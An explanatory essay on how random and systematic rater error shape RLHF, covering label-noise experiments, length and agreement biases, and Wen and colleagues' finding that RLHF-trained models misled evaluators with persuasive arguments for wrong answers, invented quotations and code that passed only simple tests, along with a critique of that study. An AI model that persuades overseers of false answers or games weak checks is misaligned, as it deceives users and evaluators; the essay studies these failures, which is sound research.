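Randomly swapping half the labels in a preference dataset removes their information, so it tests how noise alone affects optimization. Wu trained reward models on Anthropic's helpful-harmless data after swapping up to 50% of the labels, and used them for best-of-n with n up to 64. At 50%, the proxy reward still rose with n, but the chosen responses were no better or worse than random ones. The gold standard was a reward model trained on the original labels, so it would have missed any bias those labels contained.

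### Errors that most annotators share

AlpacaFarm's bias measure cannot detect errors that most crowdworkers share, because it treats their majority vote as correct, which makes human bias zero by definition. If most crowdworkers prefer a confident false answer to a hesitant true one, a simulated annotator who picks the true one counts as biased.

The win rate has the same limitation, because it would rise whether a model improved or fooled crowdworkers. The fall after the peak reveals failures that people could see, but the rise before it may include some they missed.

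The crowdworkers had preferences that an optimizer could exploit. They chose the longer response 62% of the time and the one with a list 69% of the time. The simulated annotators had similar preferences, at 64% and 63%. Optimization on human labels also made answers longer, from an average of 278 characters for the starting model to 479 for best-of-4, 565 for best-of-16 and 680 for best-of-128.

Longer answers are often better, so this is not yet evidence of error. When asked "Who made Berlin?", the starting model replied that the German people did. The PPO model trained on human labels wrote a short history of the city, which is more useful but mentions a "Mayor Otto von Bismarck". Bismarck was chancellor of Germany and never mayor of Berlin. Dubois and colleagues say it is unclear whether their trained models became more factually accurate.

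Length may also explain a surprising result in the human evaluation, where the seven-billion-parameter PPO model scored 55% and ChatGPT 53%. The team had told ChatGPT to keep its answers short, and its answers averaged 333 characters. In a later automatic evaluation without that limit, ChatGPT won 89% of its comparisons and the PPO model won 44%. Length alone was not enough to win approval, though, since the LLaMA model before any fine-tuning averaged 950 characters per answer and human judges preferred its answers in only 6.5% of comparisons.

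Random label flips would weaken a bias toward longer responses. If the longer response wins 62% of otherwise equal pairs, a Bradley-Terry model learns a reward gap of about 0.49. Flipping 25% of the labels at random lowers the win rate to 56% and the gap to about 0.24. Collecting more labels without flips would leave the gap at about 0.49 and make the estimate more precise.

Raters also share a preference for agreement with the user. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes Sharma and colleagues' analysis of Anthropic's helpful-harmless data, which found that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs. Optimizing against preference models sometimes sacrificed truth for agreement. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives conditions under which preference data lead to a biased reward, which then changes the model's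 behaviour.

### Approval without correctness

Researchers need tasks with known answers to find out whether people are fooled. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used two. In the first, a model read a question about a story of about 5,000 tokens, chose one of two answers and argued for it. In the second, it wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed all the dataset's test cases for that problem, 34 on average.

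The team trained seven-billion-parameter models with PPO. For the questions, they used two reward models in separate runs. One was a general model trained on users' choices on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, and the other was a task-specific model trained on people's judgements of arguments about such stories. For the programs, the reward was 1 for passing the two simplest test cases and 0 otherwise, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

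The evaluators were 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program in Python. The readers had three minutes to judge an answer and could consult the story, while the students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements and did not know whether an output came from before or after RLHF.

| Set-up | Change in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs judged correct |
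|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. Carelessness doesn't explain the result, because evaluators used the full three minutes on answers from both models and spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF. When the team instead rewarded actual correctness, correctness rose, and the share of wrong outputs that people accepted rose far less.

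The last column helps show whether evaluators were confused or persuaded. Evaluators guessing at random would accept half of the wrong answers. After RLHF, the actual evaluators accepted 65% to 70% of them, even though "unsure" did not count as acceptance, so the arguments must have swayed them towards the wrong answer. Before RLHF, an argument for a wrong answer sometimes supported both options. Afterwards the arguments were more consistent, and some contained invented statistics or quotations that evaluators found convincing.

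For programs, 48% is low enough that confusion could explain it. The code had become harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. But people tended to write simple tests, so those tests also shared a blind spot. In one case, a program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 27% of the tests in the dataset.

More votes would not have corrected the judgements about the stories. If evaluators err independently and every wrong answer is equally convincing, a majority of three would accept 45% of wrong answers before RLHF with the general reward model, slightly fewer than one evaluator would. After RLHF, the majority would accept 79%, compared with 70% for one evaluator. Two evaluators would also agree on these answers more often, 58% of the time instead of 50%, so anyone using disagreement to detect exploited raters would mistake the change for an improvement.

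The programming result also directly undermines the fourth step of the argument. The reward there came from running two fixed tests, so the same program always got the same score. People still accepted more wrong programs, even though the reward didn't depend on noisy labels.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a related pattern. After RLHF, more than 80% of responses received the evaluators' top rating, an increase of 48%. On a benchmark of political neutrality, weasel words rose by 9.8% and empty rhetoric by 6.1%. Unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements) each rose by about 4%. These results measure misleading language rather than whether answers are correct, so they support the finding about false answers only indirectly.

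### The stories that the reward model never saw

Other researchers later examined the code for the story questions and found that the reward models received the question, the two options and the argument, but not the story. The reward models could therefore reward an argument for sounding right but could not check whether it was. The language model also lacked most of each story during training. GPT-4o judged about 87% of the questions unanswerable from the shortened stories. A model trained this way can hardly learn to answer correctly, so the obvious way to raise its reward is to learn to be persuasive.

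The critics reran the set-up with the general reward model. With the original code, the proxy reward rose while correctness fell slightly, as before. They then switched to a newer Llama model, had it reason before answering, and gave both models the full stories. Correctness rose to about 70% along with the reward. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, correctness stayed near chance instead of falling.

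The original team replied that they had withheld the story to imitate people who have no time to check a long text, and that many developers shorten inputs because their computing power is limited. They had not rewarded deception or trained the model on examples of it.

The critique makes it doubtful that ordinary RLHF misleads people as much as these figures suggest. But the critics reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human measurements, so the critique doesn't overturn those measurements. For the programming tasks, they found that about a third of the task descriptions had been cut short and that a tight limit on output length could have encouraged dense code, but they did not test how much either problem mattered.

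The raters were exploitable because not having the stories made their errors systematic. A reward model without access to the story makes the same mistake about every well-argued false answer, so querying it again or training it on more judgements made without the story would not help.

### Random error, systematic error and the majority

People on online AI safety forums have argued over whether rater error is a serious danger. One side points out that neural networks tolerate a lot of label noise. Networks trained on images of handwritten digits still did well with twenty noisy labels for every correct one, as long as the correct label remained slightly more common than any single wrong one. If that carries over to human ratings, biased raters should make a model only slightly worse.

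The other side replies that people's errors are predictable. A model that predicts ratings perfectly has also learned when raters will be wrong, and a model that maximizes ratings will favor those cases. The digit experiments fit this view too, since accuracy fell from nearly 90% to about 50% when one wrong label became as common as the correct one.

Both sides also cite OpenAI's experiments in which a strong model learned from a weaker model's labels. Encouragingly, stronger students copied fewer of their supervisor's mistakes. But by one participant's rough estimate, a typical student was wrong on 34% of questions and made the same error as its supervisor on 28% of all questions. Another participant objected that two models would share some errors even if both had learned from correct labels, so the student may not have copied all of the shared errors.

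Much of the dispute depends on whether the majority of raters is right. If it is, more labels make up for the information lost to random errors, but if it is wrong, more labels reinforce the error. The digit experiments used a fixed set of images, so the majority label for each image didn't change, whereas RLHF changes the responses that people judge. In the experiment with stories, wrong answers convinced a minority of evaluators before training and a clear majority afterwards. Even if raters are right about most ordinary responses, an optimizer may find the kinds of responses that most raters get wrong.

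### How noise could still help to fool people

A better version of the argument from noise is that random errors make raters easier to exploit indirectly. As the previous section showed, random flips shrink the reward for correctness more than the reward for politeness or tidiness. Wu found a similar shift towards length. The correlation between a response's length and its score was 0.16 for a reward model trained on the original labels and 0.39 for one trained with half of them swapped, although the two figures use different kinds of correlation. Optimizing for such scores will produce long, polished answers, which people may approve of more than their content deserves. AlpacaFarm's human experiment doesn't fit this well, because PPO's answers became shorter after the peak and people liked them less.

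Disagreement might also mark questions on which people are easy to sway. Wu asked 50 people to choose between pairs of responses and then justify their choices. In four trials per person, the justification page showed the rejected response as if it were the chosen one. Participants failed to notice 91% of these swaps, and some praised details found only in the response they had rejected.

This suggests that many of the choices were loosely held. But the swap came after the choice, so the experiment doesn't measure how often a persuasive response could have changed the choice. The argument that noisy raters are exploitable depends on weak preferences being easier to overturn than strong ones, and Wu found this only in the language-model judges.

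In another test, reversing the labels on the closest 30% of pairs nearly destroyed the reward model's signal, while reversing the clearest 30% left it largely intact. Wu takes this as a sign that tests with random noise understate the danger. However, reversing every label on the close pairs is a systematic error. When Gao, Alon and Metzler concentrated random errors on close pairs, they did about as much harm as random errors spread evenly across all pairs.

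Noisy judges can also miss a real decline. With 805 judgements per model, a fall in win rate from 55% to 50% is about two standard errors. If random errors flip a quarter of the judgements, the expected fall shrinks to 2.5 points, and detecting it equally well takes about 3,200 judgements per model. A developer with fewer judgements might keep optimizing past the peak. Collecting more judgements would solve that problem but would not expose a false answer that convinces most people.

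A direct test of the argument would measure how consistently each rater judges repeated pairs before training, and then how many of the optimized model's false answers that rater accepts. If random error makes raters exploitable, the least consistent raters should accept the most false answers. If shared bias is the cause, consistent raters should accept about as many as inconsistent ones.
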